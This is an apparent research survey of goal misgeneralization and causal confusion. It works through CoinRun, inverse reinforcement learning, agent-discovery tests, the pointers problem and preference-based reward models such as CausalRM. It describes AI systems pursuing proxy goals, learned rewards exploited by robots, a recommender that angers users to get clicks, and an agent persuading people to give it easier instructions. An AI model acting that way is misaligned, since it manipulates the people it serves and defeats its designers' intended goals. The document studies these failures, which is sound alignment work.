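The version without the human choice maximized the average of the two candidate rewards. Shah and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which a system keeps several policies that fit the training data and asks a person what to do when the policies disagree. They warn that such a system may be too cautious if it acts only when all the policies agree.

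ACE also had 100,000 extra steps of practice on the new kind of level, which could have improved its general skill. But the original training lasted 200 million steps, and in one level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, ACE went back for the coin. A more serious limitation is that the algorithm is proprietary and the paper tests it in only one game, so it is hard to judge whether it would produce the right pair of goals elsewhere.

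The method still needs varied levels, although those levels do not need rewards. In the original training levels, every image of a successful finish shows both the coin and the end wall, so a person could not have used those images to show which one mattered.

### Hiding the proxy from the agent

Another approach is to remove the misleading information from the agent's input. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of causal methods in reinforcement learning, tested this on CartPole, a task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Four numbers describe the position and motion of the cart and pole. The researchers added eight more to the input, which indicated the best action in training but were random noise in the test.

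A standard agent received all 12 numbers, while an agent called CausalPPO received only the original four. The table shows their average scores out of 500.

| Pole | CausalPPO, training | CausalPPO, test | Standard agent, training | Standard agent, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 | 500 | 416 | 15 |
| Twice as long | 487 | 487 | 460 | 23 |
| Three times as heavy | 346 | 347 | 490 | 14 |

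Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that CausalPPO removed at least 99.8% of the drop in performance between training and test. But the test changed only the eight numbers that CausalPPO never received, so the change could not have lowered its performance. The researchers had already decided which inputs were causal, which is the difficult part of the problem. With the heavy pole, CausalPPO also scored much lower in training than the standard agent, and the percentage does not account for that difference.

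The standard agent scored 15, which means that the pole fell almost immediately. The agent had lost its skill, so its failure was not goal misgeneralization either.

Hiding inputs would be difficult in CoinRun even for someone who knew the proxy. They could erase the end wall from the screen, but the actor had learned to move right, and no part of the screen corresponds to moving right.

### What experiments can identify

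All these methods try to provide evidence that separates one goal from another. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked how much such evidence can achieve. They distinguished two reasons why an observer using inverse reinforcement learning may be unable to work out an optimal agent's reward function.

Representational unidentifiability occurs when different numbers describe the same incentives. An agent that gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for reaching four squares behaves exactly like one that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, in every possible environment. No experiment can tell them apart, but the difference does not matter. (Amin and Singh also include the case of an agent that gets the same reward everywhere, since any behaviour is optimal for it.)

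Experimental unidentifiability occurs when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in the environments observed so far. For example, suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to square x, and that path passes through square y. The agent may value only x, or it may also value y a little. Moving the walls so that y is close and x is far away can reveal which is true.

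Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can arise from experimental unidentifiability, as it does in CoinRun. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that many training strategies carry this risk.

Amin and Singh showed that experiments can remove this kind of ambiguity surprisingly quickly if the experimenter can make any action lead to any square. Their procedure has three steps:

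1. Offer the agent choices between pairs of squares, with many pairs in each environment. Keep the preferred squares and repeat until only the best one is left.
2. Find the worst square in the same way.
3. For every other square, let the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst squares. Adjust the odds until the agent is almost indifferent, which reveals the square's relative value.

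Each round halves the remaining possibilities. For 100 squares and a precision of 0.01, each step takes about seven environments, so about 21 are enough for all three steps.

Real experimenters have less control. In a simulation, Amin and Singh let the observer change only the walls of a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the error in the estimated rewards was more than 5 at best. The error was 0.97 after 25 random mazes and 0.27 after 25 mazes chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible. The random mazes seemed to stop helping after a while, perhaps because typical mazes provided no further information. Selecting levels by regret has a similar advantage over sampling them at random.

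*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to agents that perform several tasks. It notes that the ambiguity remains even when a person and a machine work together to resolve it in a single environment.

These results assume that the observer has a complete list of the states that might matter. If a reward depended on the colour of the walls and the list contained only positions, rearranging the maze would never reveal that dependence. Similarly, a program that searches for high-regret levels can find combinations nobody thought of, but it can change only the features its designers made adjustable.

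Outside games, many conditions stay the same throughout training without anyone having listed them. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. It may learn to book restaurants instead of arranging meetings where she prefers. More examples of her dinners would not separate the two goals. Examples from a pandemic would, but only if someone thought to include them or a search could generate them.

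## Does an agent that pursues a proxy hold a false belief or a different goal?

An assistant that keeps booking restaurants during a pandemic may falsely believe that its user still wants to eat out. If it instead knows that she would rather meet elsewhere and books restaurants anyway, it has a different goal from the one its designers intended.

Causal confusion is a mistake about what causes what in the world. In de Haan and colleagues' driving example, the network treats the brake light as a reason to brake. An agent with a wrong goal need not be mistaken about anything. The confounding account's phrase "reliance on the wrong variable" could describe either problem, but the remedies differ. Better information should change what a mistaken agent does, but an agent with a different goal could use it to pursue that goal more effectively.

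### Two imagined CoinRun agents

Suppose one CoinRun agent, the mistaken agent, wants reward and believes that touching the end wall produces it. A second, the informed agent, knows that the coin produces the reward but wants to reach the wall. Suppose also that both agents can see their rewards and remember earlier episodes, and that the game continues after the character touches the coin.

| Situation | Mistaken agent | Informed agent |
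|---|---|---|
| Training levels | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Coin in a random place | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| The wall repeatedly brings no reward | Starts trying other things | Keeps going to the wall |
| Predicting the reward for reaching the wall without the coin | Predicts 10 | Predicts 0 |
| A gate blocks the wall until the agent earns a reward | Does not know how to open it | Gets the coin, then goes to the wall |
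| Further training with coins in random places | Learns to get the coin | Learns to get the coin |

The random-coin test cannot distinguish an agent with a false belief from one with a different goal, at least until the mistaken agent has had time to learn from its failures. Further training cannot distinguish them either, because it reinforces any change that makes the agent collect coins. So when training on varied levels works, we can't tell whether it corrected a belief or replaced a goal.

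The other three situations distinguish the agents because the right response depends on what the agent believes about the reward. These tests can still be misleading, because a mistaken agent that is very sure of its belief may keep going to the wall for a long time, as an agent with a different goal would.

The CoinRun agent has no memory, so it cannot learn from an unrewarded episode. The critic's estimate is the closest thing it has to a belief about reward. That estimate was wrong in the test levels, but the actor does not use it to choose moves. The agent that followed a partner around coloured spheres is a better test case because it could observe its past rewards. It kept following the wrong partner despite repeated penalties. That could mean it had a different goal, or that it had never learned to draw conclusions from penalties.

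*General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), describes a relationship between an agent's policy, its goal and its model of the world. Given two of them, one can often work out the third. The CoinRun agent's running to the wall suggests a false belief if we assume that it wants reward, but a different goal if we assume that it understands the game.

### What a robust agent must know

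One might expect a very capable agent to avoid causal mistakes. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) contains a theorem that supports this under certain conditions. In the theorem, an agent chooses a decision to maximize a utility, a number that depends on the decision and on variables in the environment. The environment then changes through local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, or through a random choice among several such interventions.

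If the agent decides optimally after every such change, then for almost all tasks its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility. If the agent has a small regret, the reconstruction is approximate. It may miss weak arrows, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret.

The proof looks for the points at which the best decision switches. The barometer example from the first section shows the idea. Suppose an agent bets on whether there will be a storm, without seeing the barometer or knowing the air pressure, and earns 1 for a correct bet. Storms come on 18% of days, so it should bet against one. Now suppose someone can create a storm, and does so with probability q. The chance of a storm becomes:

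q + (1 − q) × 0.18

This reaches one half when q is about 0.39. An observer who sees the agent switch its bet at that point can calculate the 18% from it.

Next, someone fixes the barometer's pointer at "low" and tells the agent they have done so. An agent that knows the pointer does not affect storms still switches to betting on a storm at q = 0.39. An agent that thinks the pointer causes storms expects them on 50% of days, so it switches as soon as q is above zero. At q = 0.2 it bets on a storm and wins 34% of the time. Betting against one would win 66% of the time, so its causal confusion produces regret.

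The theorem has several assumptions:

- The observer knows the agent's utility.
- The agent knows what has changed in the environment.
- The agent copes with interventions on every variable in the environment.
- At least some changes in the environment alter the best decision.
- The agent's decision does not affect the other variables that determine its utility, just as a bet does not affect the weather.

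The last assumption excludes CoinRun, where the character's moves determine whether it reaches the coin. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this assumption, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

Richens and colleagues proved a related result for agents whose actions change their surroundings. Their agent accepts instructions consisting of up to n sub-goals, and its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate. From its policy, one can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most:

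√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If n = 51 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1 for an outcome that occurs half the time. The proof requires that the agent can see its whole environment and accepts many different goals as instructions, but the CoinRun agent takes no instructions about its goal.

Neither theorem determines which goal an agent will learn. Richens and Everitt take the utility as given and show what an agent must know to achieve high utility. An agent that could reach the wall in every kind of altered level would need to know how platforms and monsters affect its chances of getting there, but it would not need to know what the coin does. Richens and Everitt also prove that a causal model of the environment is enough to find the best policy for any utility that depends on the model's variables. Two agents could therefore use the same model even if one's goal was the coin and the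 other's was the wall.

We also can't infer from an agent's high regret that it lacks a causal model, because the informed agent knows exactly where the reward comes from and still fails to collect it.

### What training behaviour leaves open

Even when an observer knows what an agent wants, the agent's behaviour in training may not reveal what it would do elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an observer who has seen an agent's decisions and their results in one environment and wants to predict the agent's decision after an intervention. The agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to an internal causal model, and its beliefs are the probabilities that this model implies. The model is grounded, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment.

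In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. The AI then treats patients who also take a second drug, which puts all these patients' blood pressure in that range.

| Treatment | In range, recover | In range, do not recover | Outside range | Possible recovery rate with the second drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
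| A | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% to 80% |
| B | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% to 100% |

The second drug changes nothing for the 40% who were already in the range, so the training data show how they will do. It would change the blood pressure of the other 60%, and the data don't show how many of them would then recover. It could be all or none, so in the AI's model the advantage of B over A could be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points.

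An observer can rule out a treatment only if its highest possible recovery rate is below the other's lowest. Here the ranges overlap. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the training data equally well. In one, B would cure 80% of patients and A 20%. In the other, B would cure 40% and A 80%.

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the end, so there is no equivalent of the informative 40%, and the data would leave the full range of outcomes open. The mistaken agent believes that reaching the wall brings a reward, which is true in every training level and false only in levels the agent has never seen.

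Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has adopted a different objective from the one the observer measures. An observer who knows nothing about how the two are related can't rule out any decision. Suppose instead that the medical AI pursues its own notion of health, which counts at least 90% of the patients who recover as healthy. The lower bound on B's advantage then falls from −40 to −64 points, and the lower bound on A's from −80 to −82. These bounds hold however the two objectives are related after the intervention.

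An unexpected choice of treatment could therefore reflect a different belief about the second drug or a different notion of health. Knowing that the two objectives usually agree in training helps only to the extent that training includes situations like the new one.

### Goals as explanations of a path

A more basic question is when we should attribute a goal to a system at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. An agent chooses actions that serve some goal, perhaps with occasional mistakes, while a device follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this comparison. For a recorded path τ, they calculate:

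p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × P(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × P(d)

The first sum covers possible goals R and the second covers possible rules d. P(R) and P(d) are the probabilities the observer gives them before seeing the path. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, then:

P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ))

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if, in the new environment, it earns little reward and p_agent is higher than p_device on average. The table gives all four results from the 20-by-20 grid world in the first section. Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean the explanation makes the path more probable.

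| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its training location | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the goal's former location after it has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal in its new location | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation for the second path identifies an agent, but it cannot distinguish a wrong goal from a false belief. It treats each accessible square as a possible goal and assumes that the agent knows the layout. An agent that wanted to reach the real goal but believed the goal had not moved would take the same path.

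Orseau and colleagues allow an agent's model of its environment to be imperfect, so one could add mistaken agents to the list of explanations. But if a wrong goal and a false belief make the path equally probable, seeing the path leaves their relative odds unchanged:

P(wrong goal | τ) / P(false belief | τ) = P(wrong goal) / P(false belief)

Whether a system counts as an agent or a device also depends on which goals and rules the observer considers. In one example from Orseau and colleagues, a system moves along the walls of a small grid, and a simple rule for turning whenever it faces a wall explains its path better than a goal of avoiding walls. The CoinRun actor is harder to classify as a device because it jumps over obstacles and avoids monsters as well as moving right, so a complete rule for its behaviour would be much longer than "move right". A short description of a goal may then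 be the better explanation, as Orseau and colleagues argue for a Go-playing network that reacts to each position without searching ahead.

### Goals as reasons to adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that when we compare explanations of a system's behaviour, we consider only what the system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects.

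Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it chose to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Changing either probability can change the best choice:

| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance that cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left |
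|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

An ordinary causal graph of the example is:

mouse's choice → position → gets cheese

A mechanised causal graph adds a node for the mechanism of each variable, and these nodes can affect one another. Here the mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the rule for placing the cheese:

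slipperiness → policy ← cheese placement

These arrows exist because a mouse that knows about a change in the ice or the cheese will adapt its policy. An experimenter can find out which variable the mouse values for its own sake by cutting the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, for example by handing out cheese at random wherever the mouse is. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting cheese. The arrow from cheese placement remains under the corresponding test, because getting the cheese has no further effects in the graph. Kenton and colleagues call such an arrow terminal, and it identifies getting the cheese as the goal.

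The same test would separate the two imagined CoinRun agents. If both learned that the wall has no connection with reward, the mistaken agent would stop going to it and the informed agent would continue. The test works because the agent must know about the change, for instance from many repeated episodes, so its behavior then reflects its goal rather than a false belief.

The deployed CoinRun policy cannot take this test, because it no longer changes, but retraining it with the coins moved would produce a policy that goes to the coin. The verdict therefore depends on whether the system includes the training process:

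| Boundary of the system | Does it adapt to a moved coin? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed policy alone | No | Not an agent |
| Policy and training process | Yes, through retraining | An agent that pursues reward |

Neither boundary produces an agent whose goal is to reach the end of the level. Under the definition used by Langosco and colleagues, a fixed policy can have such a goal, because the goal only has to explain the policy's path. That definition is therefore more useful for describing what a deployed policy does. The test of adaptation is better for finding out what a training process selects for, and Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. A policy that can learn from experience after deployment might count as an agent by itself.

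*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a system such as a thermostat is an agent depends on the observer's frame of reference. A thermostat will not adapt if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The choice of variables also matters, including how finely one describes a goal. If the mouse's graph left out the cheese, the procedure Kenton and colleagues use would label the mouse's position as its goal.

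## Is the intended goal a variable in the graph?

The confounding account describes an agent as relying on one variable when its designers wanted it to respond to another. This makes sense only if the graph has a node for the intended goal and it is clear what intervening on that node would mean.

### Collecting the coin

CoinRun is an easy case because the game's program stores the coin's position, which the reward rule reads and an experimenter can change.

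But the intended goal is to collect the coin, which is a relation between the coin and the character. We can give it its own node, with the value 1 when the character touches the coin and 0 otherwise:

character's position ⇒ coin collected ⇐ coin's position

The double arrows mean that the two positions constitute the new variable rather than cause it. An experimenter can break an ordinary causal link, for example by rewriting the rule that puts the coin next to the wall, but cannot break a double arrow, because the character and the coin cannot touch when they are in different places. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong (2022) uses double arrows this way and notes that the usual definition of an ideal intervention assumes a graph without them. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) describes a framework for graphs in which some variables fix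 others without causing them.

Any goal can have a node of this kind, even "collect the coin or touch the wall". The harder question is what it means to intervene on it. Suppose the character is at position 40, the coin at 25 and the wall at 60. There are at least two ways to set "coin collected" to 1:

| Intervention | Character | Coin | Reward | Character's distance from the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
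| Move the coin to the character | 40 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Move the character to the coin | 25 | 25 | 10 | 35 |

Both ways of guaranteeing the coin have the same effect on the reward, but they affect the distance from the wall differently and show the agent different screens. An experimenter who guarantees the coin to test whether the agent still works for it therefore has to report how they did so.

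### Total cholesterol

The standard example of an ambiguous intervention is medical. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who study the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease without knowing that total cholesterol combines HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. Spirtes and Scheines assume that 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, which gives the shares of people in the table.

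| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Setting someone's total to "medium" gives them a risk of 10% or 80%, depending on which component is high. Among people whose total is already medium, the rate is 61%. A randomized trial would produce a single figure that depended on the drug used, and no one could tell from the results that it did.

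In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total and is 30% at the medium level, however someone reaches it, so the total has a definite effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes another disease, whose risk at a medium total is still 90% or 20%, depending on whether HDL is high. A variable can therefore be suitable for studying one effect and unsuitable for another. For example, "coin collected" is suitable for studying the effect on the reward but not the effect on the distance from the wall.

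Dong points out that a poor choice of variables can produce a misleading association even without a confounder, and that the usual adjustments cannot remove it. For example, if someone holds HDL fixed, an intervention on total cholesterol becomes an intervention on LDL. The solution is to use HDL and LDL as separate variables. So we can't assume that a misleading correlation in an agent's training data comes from a common cause.

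Poorly defined variables also mislead methods that infer causal graphs from data, as *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) illustrates. In the first cholesterol example, Spirtes and Scheines list 12 questions about whether one measured variable affects another. Six of them seem answerable from the data if we assume that interventions are unambiguous, but only two are answerable without that assumption. One of the lost answers is that total cholesterol has no effect on the disease caused by HDL, which would be wrong for anyone who changed the total by changing HDL.

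### Which summaries are good enough?

Most useful variables summarize many details, so we need a way to tell acceptable summaries from ambiguous ones. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward proposes that a summary variable counts as a cause of some effect only if all, or almost all, of the ways to produce a given value have the same effect. The temperature of a gas passes this test for pressure, because the many arrangements of molecules that share a temperature produce almost the same pressure.

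In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) objects that Woodward's earlier account of causal explanation puts too few limits on the choice of variables, so it either fails to favour high-level explanations or favours ones that are too abstract.

Goals are especially open to this objection. Suppose we define "success" as any state of the game that earns 10 points. Every way of producing success has the same effect on the reward, so the variable passes Woodward's test. But it would also pass if the game gave the points for reaching the wall, so adding it to the graph does not explain why the agent went wrong. Woodward suspects that a good summary must also be coherent in some way and correspond to something people can measure or manipulate at its own level, but does not know how to state this condition precisely.

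*But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a post by Dalcy, explains a formal test from a 2017 paper by Rubenstein. It compares a detailed model with a summary model, using a rule that translates states and interventions from one to the other. The summary is consistent if two procedures always give the same answer:

1. Intervene in the detailed model, then translate the result.
2. Translate the starting state and the intervention, then intervene in the summary model.

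Every intervention in the summary model must also correspond to something one can do in the detailed model. Total cholesterol fails the test in the first example. Raising HDL and raising LDL both translate to "set the total to medium", but the summary model gives only one risk of heart disease for that intervention.

Dalcy is concerned with methods for discovering agents and their goals from experiments, such as Kenton and colleagues' method. These methods start from convenient variables, like the mouse's position and whether it gets cheese. With a real neural network, the detailed model is an enormous computation, and someone must decide which of its numbers to edit to intervene on a high-level variable. The test also needs a detailed model that people already trust, such as the game's code in CoinRun.

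People may not agree on what the variable includes for a goal like "be helpful". Dong describes this problem for race. Some people consider race biological and others consider it social, so "changing someone's race" could mean changing different things. Similarly, suppose one designer thinks a friendly tone is part of being helpful and another does not. If an experiment changes only the tone of an answer, the first designer will say that it changed the target and the second that it changed a proxy.

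Dong doesn't conclude that people should abandon every imprecise variable. Biodiversity is a poor guide to ecosystem stability in general, but it may be a well-defined cause among ecosystems whose species interact in similar ways. "Helpful" may likewise be precise enough for comparing answers to arithmetic questions, even if it isn't for comparing advice about divorce.

### This cheese or any cheese

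A related problem, which may be called the grain problem, is how finely to describe a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask what it means to say that a mouse has the goal of eating the cheese. The mouse may want this particular piece or any piece, and it may want to eat it now or claim it and eat it later. One can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and it is hard to tell whether the agent's goal includes that condition.

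Rajcic and Søgaard direct much of their criticism at a measure of goal-directedness that MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. It is based on how well one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that they optimize a particular utility function. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no such measure is objective. In their view, these measures describe how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

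Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections have technical answers. One is that a mouse wandering at random in a maze without cheese looks optimal at getting cheese, because every path is equally good. MacDermott and colleagues proved that their measure gives zero for any goal the system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether a system can affect a goal may depend on how one models the situation. They also object that the measure does not separate wanting a goal from being able to achieve it. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues proposed separating the two by first testing what an agent can do and then comparing its behaviour with the best possible for an agent with those abilities.

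The grain problem needs a different answer. Suppose experimenters let a mouse see a piece of cheese, then move it to another part of the maze and put a fresh piece nearer the mouse. If the mouse goes to the fresh piece in 95 of 100 trials, "any cheese" predicts its behaviour much better than "the original piece". This finding is objective in the ordinary sense, since another laboratory that repeated the experiment should get a similar result. The experiment can't show that "any cheese" is the complete description of the goal, because someone can always propose a finer one. But if two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, it makes no practical difference which is right.

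Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that a measurement depends on which candidate goals the experimenters compare, but this does not make the comparison itself subjective. They also argue that calculations become intractable when several agents respond to one another, but a quantity can be objective even if it is hard to calculate. They accept that such measures may be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions.

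How finely to define an intended goal is partly a choice. CoinRun's reward rule settles it, because any contact with the coin counts if it happens before the episode ends. In the maze with the yellow line, the reward rule left it open. The variable "goal object reached" had a definite value in every training maze, but in the test mazes, which had a red line and a yellow gem, it had none until someone decided what the agent was meant to collect.

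The environment may also help determine the agent's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They think the mouse can still have the goal of finding cheese. If so, moving it to a place with yellow flowers might change its goal without changing anything in its brain. On the confounding account, the mouse was instead pursuing yellow things all along. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour, so an experiment with flowers could not show which is right.

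### Goals in people's models of the world

Outside games, what people want may not correspond to any variable in the environment. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that human values depend on latent variables in people's own models of the world, which are variables they infer rather than observe directly. For example, people care about trees, cars and whether their friends are happy, but they infer these things from what they see and hear.

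Wentworth represents a person as an agent with a causal graph of the world, who chooses the action that maximizes:

E[u(X) | do(action)]

Here X stands for all the variables in the person's graph, and u is a utility function for how much the person values each possible state of them. The person may never learn the true values of many of these variables. For example, someone can care about the happiness of people they will never meet, and their choices may not show that they care because they cannot affect that happiness.

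The pointers problem is to find which variables in the environment, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model. It also includes the question of what "correspond" means. The answer varies from one variable to another:

| What the person values | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| The coin in a game | A position stored by the program |
| Trees | A pattern that recurs across the world and helps with prediction |
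| The happiness of ghosts | Probably nothing |

Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with just believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, no variable in the environment can represent this goal. The person's own model of the world would include such a variable, but that model may make bad predictions, and a more accurate one may not include ghosts.

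Wentworth also describes an AI system that learns what people want by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank these worlds. People rank a world lower if they see news pictures of mass graves, but they often don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The system may therefore learn to prefer worlds where killings stay out of the news. The graph is:

killings → news pictures → person's ranking

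The news pictures are a mediator that carries information about the target to the person who gives the feedback, so this is not a case of a common cause. The graph also assumes that "killings" in the person's model corresponds to something in the world. That is reasonable here, but it treats the pointers problem as already solved for this variable.

Some people doubt that the problem will be difficult for advanced AI, because a capable system will understand what people mean by words such as "happy". That understanding may help to find the right variable, though the system's concept could still differ from the person's in unusual cases. A system could also understand the goal perfectly and still pursue a different one, like the informed CoinRun agent.

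### Rewards learned from preferences

When designers can't write down a reward, they can train a model to predict which of two behaviours people prefer, then use its predictions as the reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), an early systematic study of how this can go wrong, draws a graph with two groups of features. One group affects the true reward and therefore people's preferences. The other does not affect the reward but may correlate with the first, perhaps through a common cause.

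They tested this on three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 comparisons for each. The table shows how accurately the learned reward predicted preferences in new comparisons, and how often robots succeeded after training on the learned reward or the true one.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
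| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Robots trained on the learned reward also scored higher on it than robots that did the task well. The training algorithm had therefore optimized the reward successfully, and the reward itself was wrong. Tien and colleagues contrast this with goal misgeneralization, in which the true reward is available throughout training.

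In the target task, removing irrelevant features such as the angles and speeds of the robot's joints greatly improved its performance, as the graph would suggest. The feeding task fits the graph less well. The spoon almost always approached the person's mouth from the front, and the model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between the two. That distance is 10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and −10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres past it, so moving the spoon past the mouth earns a higher reward than feeding the person. The model used the right variable but learned the wrong relationship between it and the reward, which can happen without a second variable that shares a cause with the first.

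Tien and colleagues generated the preferences with a program that applied each task's predefined reward function, so the true reward was a variable in their graph by construction. When human raters supply the preferences, nobody has a formula for the true reward.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, apply a similar graph to language models. (They are a different group from the one that studied tags on search questions.) RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their method, CausalRM, divides a language model's internal representation of an answer into two parts, which they call causal and non-causal factors. It then trains them as follows:

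1. The causal part alone predicts which answer people prefer, and a penalty limits how much information it holds.
2. A second predictor tries to predict preferences from the non-causal part, and training changes that part to make this difficult.
3. The two parts together must contain enough information to reconstruct the original representation.

CausalRM predicted preferences somewhat better than a standard reward model. Yang and colleagues also tested whether CausalRM would rely on a phrase that has nothing to do with quality. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the dialogue training data. In the test data they added it to 30% of both, so the phrase no longer predicted which answer was preferred.

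| Result | Standard model | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on mathematics, familiar tests | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Accuracy on mathematics, new tests | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy on dialogue, familiar tests | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy on dialogue, new tests | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Change caused by the phrase, familiar tests | −11.4 points | −1.7 points |
| Change caused by the phrase, new tests | −5.8 points | −1.1 points |

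A language model trained on CausalRM's rewards also solved more mathematics problems than one trained on the standard model's rewards, with 74.0% correct against 67.8% on familiar tests.

These are useful improvements, but they do not show that the method found the causes of the reward. The training procedure sorts information by how well it predicts preferences, without any interventions. By that standard, the added phrase should have counted as causal. If the researchers added it to each answer independently, exactly one answer contained it in 68% of training pairs, and that answer was preferred 94% of the time. Choosing the answer with the phrase in those pairs and guessing in the rest would be right 80% of the time, which is better than CausalRM's accuracy on ordinary dialogue. The model's resistance to the phrase must therefore come from something else, perhaps the limit on information.

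Yang and colleagues also require the reward to be statistically independent of the non-causal factors, such as an answer's length. This can be the wrong requirement, because if thorough answers tend to be longer, a reward for thoroughness should correlate with length. The designers want the reward to stay the same when an answer is padded without being improved, which is a claim about an intervention. The researchers compared the average rewards of different answers and found that CausalRM's hardly varied with length, but testing the claim directly would require padding or shortening the same answers.

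Whether a feature counts as causal also depends on whether the target is the raters' preferences or the designers' intended goal. If raters prefer a confident tone, tone is a cause of their preferences even if the designers consider it irrelevant. An experiment that changed only the tone could establish its effect on the raters, but not whether the designers should want that effect. The designers must decide that before they can label tone as causal or spurious.

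### Instructions and rules

Some goals cover both an outcome and how an agent brings it about. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, discuss a system that recommends articles and learns from users' clicks. The system can get more clicks by finding articles that users like or by changing users' moods and preferences, and its designers may want it to do only the first.

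A path-specific objective expresses this by telling the system to ignore effects that pass through certain variables. In an invented example, the system chooses between two articles:

| Article | Clicks from calm users | Clicks from angry users | Mood it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 50% | 55% | Calm |
| Outrageous | 45% | 70% | Angry |

A system that maximizes clicks chooses the outrageous article, which gets 70% once it has made users angry. A system with a path-specific objective calculates clicks as if users stayed calm, so it chooses the measured article. This calculation requires a causal model of how articles affect moods. Ward and colleagues also note that such an objective does not prevent feedback loops such as echo chambers, because the system ignores its effect on preferences but is not required to keep that effect small.

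Following instructions has a similar structure. We can add a node for it, as we did for collecting the coin:

instruction ⇒ instruction followed ⇐ agent's behaviour

The agent can again set this node to 1 in two ways. It can do what the person asked, or it can persuade the person to ask for what it was already going to do. An agent whose goal is to set the node to 1 therefore has a reason to seek easy instructions. Most people who want an obedient assistant want its behaviour to depend on their instructions and don't want it to influence those instructions to make its job easier. Their goal is an arrow from the instruction to the behaviour, with a particular mechanism, and the value of a single node does not capture it.

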